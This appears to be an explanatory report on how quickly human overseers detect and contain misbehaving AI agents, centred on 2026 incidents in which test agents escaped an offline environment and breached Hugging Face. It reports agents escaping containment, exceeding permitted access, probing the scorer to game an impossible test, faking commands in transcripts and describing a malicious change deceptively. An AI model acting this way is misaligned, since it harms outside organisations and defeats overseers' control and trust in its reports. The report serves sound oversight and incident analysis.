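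### From drivers to overseers of software agents

None of these experiments tested people who oversee software agents, so applying the results to them relies on analogy. Deadlines probably affect these overseers as they do drivers. If one team handles urgent alerts and another handles routine ones, the first will probably respond faster even if its members are no better at the job. The time left before harm occurs would be a fairer measure, as it is for drivers, if someone can estimate it.

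The effect of practice may also carry over to AI oversight. Drivers take over one second faster the second time, a gain of more than a third of the average takeover time. A company that times its overseers in frequent drills could therefore overestimate how quickly they would respond to a rare, unexpected failure. It could also mistake an acknowledged alert for an effective intervention, since an overseer can click "acknowledge" without knowing what the agent has done, much as a driver can put a hand on the wheel before understanding the situation.

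Drivers' takeover times, in seconds, do not carry over to AI oversight. A driver can usually see the hazard through the windscreen and has often practised steering and braking for years. An overseer may have to read a long log to find the mistake, then choose an action she has never taken before. Agents also often fail to notice their own errors, as when they report totals from incomplete data, so experiments in which the automation fails without warning are probably a better guide than those with a takeover request.

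Unlike a driver, an overseer may sometimes be able to pause the agent and take as long as she needs to understand the problem. In that case, how quickly she pauses it is a reasonable measure of the first step, and the quality of the repair needs a separate measure. But if the agent is halfway through moving customer records between databases, pausing it could do damage, so she has to understand the situation before she acts.

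## Detection and response times in the AI agent incidents of 2026

In driving experiments, the researchers cause the failure, so they know when it began. After a real incident, investigators have to work this out from records. They also have to keep five dates apart, because a "response time" can run between almost any two of them:

- Onset: the agent first breaks a restriction or causes harm.
- Detection: someone responsible notices.
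- Containment: the agent can no longer continue.
- Notification: the company running the agent tells those affected.
- Publication: everyone else finds out.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. The models ran as agents in an environment without internet access, with some safeguards switched off. Some agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. At first, neither company knew that the agents were OpenAI's.

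The table draws on OpenAI's August technical report, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Times are in UTC.

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | 11 July, 04:38: its servers first leak internal data | 8 July, 00:06: agents reach the internet |
| Detection | "Earlier this week", in a post of 16 July | 19 July, 12:03: alert about unusual activity |
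| Containment | 13 July, no time given | 19 July, 17:37: staff begin to stop the test runs |
| Notification | Does not apply | 20 July, no time given |
| Publication | 16 July | 21 July |

The most important missing detail is when Hugging Face detected the attack. The first leak was on a Saturday and the post appeared the following Thursday, so the post's "earlier this week" probably means Monday 13 July or later. Hugging Face cut off the agents on the 13th, so it probably detected them that day, at least 43 hours after the first leak. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that weekend alerts had been a problem.

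OpenAI's oversight played no known part in ending the attack. The alert on 19 July came six days after Hugging Face had cut off access. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. (Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* (2026) gives the date as 16 July.) On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials, and the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

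### How the start point changes the result

OpenAI stopped the first runs about five and a half hours after the alert. The next table shows the time to that same end point from different starting points. The time on 9 July comes from Hugging Face's later timeline, as summarised by the blogger Dubach.

| Start point | Date and time | Time until staff began to stop the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Agents first use an internal service to reach outside computers | 26 May, 18:24 | 54 days |
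| A security tool raises an alert about an ExploitGym run | 27 June, no time given | 22 days |
| Agents reach the internet after OpenAI rebuilds the service | 8 July, 00:06 | 11.7 days |
| First action that Hugging Face later recovered | 9 July, 02:28 | 10.6 days |
| Hugging Face's servers first leak internal data | 11 July, 04:38 | 8.5 days |
| Hugging Face publishes its disclosure | 16 July, no time given | About 3 days |
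| The alert that led OpenAI to act | 19 July, 12:03 | 5.6 hours |

The recovery time was 5.6 hours by Or's definition, which starts at detection, and 37 times as long when counted from the first leak.

The 5.6-hour figure measures the response to an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, which OpenAI states was not part of the chain of events that led to Hugging Face. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack only on 20 July, nine days after the first leak. The 5.6-hour response was also not especially fast given the agents' speed. Less than three hours after the alert, they had read 956 entries in a store of passwords, keys and other secrets.

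The measured response time also depends on which event counts as the end of the response. OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down everything using the main model's family. It then found another version still running and shut that down on 29 July. Containment took ten days from the alert if measured to that final shutdown.

METR found that many agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, 21 hours after the first leak. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some external process killed them. The remaining agents continued to take data from Hugging Face until the next day. An analyst who treated the drop in activity as containment would have set the end point too early, and could have credited someone with a response that nobody made.

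### Warnings before the attack

People at OpenAI had noticed related behaviour weeks earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent accessing the internet without permission and using an unauthorised message board that agents had set up on a shared internal service. On 27 June, two weeks before the first leak at Hugging Face, a security tool raised an alert. Responders correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

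The response to the next warning would look good in a table of recovery times. Heavy use by the agents had made the shared service unavailable late on 4 July. At 19:50 the next day, responders opened a security incident and found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. A rebuilt version was online by 01:16, less than five and a half hours later. Staff had blocked the weaknesses they knew about, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

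Agents were back on the internet 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, and they had a new message board later that day. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not known about the old board or understood its significance. The responders had restored the service quickly, but the more serious problem, the agents' behaviour, continued.

### What the recorded reasoning added

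METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied that behaviour in unusual detail. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' original reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. About 1,200 agents had used that board, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack.

METR judged from the agents' reasoning that they seemed mainly to want to understand the scorer, the program that decides whether an agent has passed. Many had concluded that their task was impossible and hoped to find a way to make the scorer pass them anyway. The agents' actions alone suggest instead that they were looking for answers to the test, because they were searching private datasets on Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) described the attack this way in July, and OpenAI's technical report gives a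 similar account.

METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. For about 60, the main motive was to understand or gain access to the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or records. METR did not check these classifications carefully and notes that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The evidence that agents were interested in the scorer is therefore much stronger than the evidence that this was their main motive.

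The distinction matters for prevention. If the agents only wanted answers, OpenAI could reduce the temptation by keeping answers off outside websites, but this wouldn't help if they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The reasoning also showed that the agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, though OpenAI had not set up such a check.

These records are not entirely reliable. METR found that agents had faked commands in about 7% of the transcripts, so that the transcript showed a different command from the one that had run. All the cases it found were small tests, but it may have missed subtler ones. OpenAI reports that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two organisations examined different logs or mean different things by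 manipulation.

The agents did not seem to try to falsify their reasoning. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on that reasoning. If so, the reasoning may be more trustworthy after an incident than the record of actions, but only as long as developers don't encourage models to disguise it.

METR also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. One agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR did not catch the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

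### Whether anyone could have acted on it in time

Much of the agents' reasoning was explicit enough to act on. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious. In a later review, OpenAI found that agents' reasoning had shown them increasingly probing their environment during one of the training runs behind the main model. That training preceded the attack, so someone could have found this warning in the records earlier.

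No person could have found it by reading everything. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (words or word fragments). A transcript of three million tokens, or about 2.25 million words, would take 150 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Only 77 hours passed between the agents' return to the internet and the first leak at Hugging Face. To use the reasoning in time, people would have needed an automatic monitor to select passages for them to read.

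OpenAI already monitored models' reasoning, but had concentrated on its staff's use of coding agents rather than on research tests. OpenAI has since extended this monitoring to training and evaluation runs of its most advanced models, and aims to cover every task in which a model has access to tools. Its new rules include:

- The system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces.
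- The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment.
- If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they should pause the activity.

OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds, and plans to specify more clearly who can decide to stop them.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, given how explicit the reasoning was, but the report gives no data to support it, such as how many false alarms the system would have raised in the same period. OpenAI also knew what to look for by the time it made the claim. METR did not test the claim, because OpenAI's safeguards and response were outside the scope of its investigation.

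Paging staff earlier might not have been enough. The alert on 27 June gave them two weeks' warning, and they investigated it but let the run continue. So the rule to pause unless an alert is clearly false could make more difference than the extra monitoring. If staff had met both 30-minute targets after the first leak at Hugging Face, they would have paused the agents more than ten hours before the first command ran on the company's servers.

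However, like other recovery times counted from detection, the 30-minute targets don't cover attacks that nobody detects. They could also encourage staff to dismiss alerts too readily, since declaring an alert false is the only way to avoid a pause. OpenAI could check for this by recording how many dismissed alerts later turn out to be real.

### Medicare and Anthropic

The delay was longer for Australia's Medicare portal. The access occurred on 18 June, OpenAI learned of it in August, and the Australian government was not told until 10 September, 84 days after onset. Detection took between 44 and 74 days, depending on the day in August, and notification took another 10 to 40. Better monitoring could speed up detection, but it wouldn't make a company report what it already knows. A recovery time measured from detection to containment could leave out nearly all of the 84 days.

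On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached outside organisations in incidents going back to April, 91 to 120 days after the first breach. Anthropic may have detected that breach in April and taken about three months or more to disclose it, or its monitoring may have missed the breach until late July. Both explanations fit the same dates, so the time between breach and disclosure can't serve as a measure of detection speed.

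Three cases from two companies are too few for a meaningful average, and they are not a random sample, because they are known only through detection and disclosure. Companies that look harder for incidents or disclose them more readily may therefore appear to have worse oversight than companies that do neither.

Much of the evidence also comes from the companies involved. OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation and could redact non-public information from its report. METR states that, except where noted, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. It stands by those conclusions but acknowledges that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions about the text. The Decoder reports METR's estimate that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.
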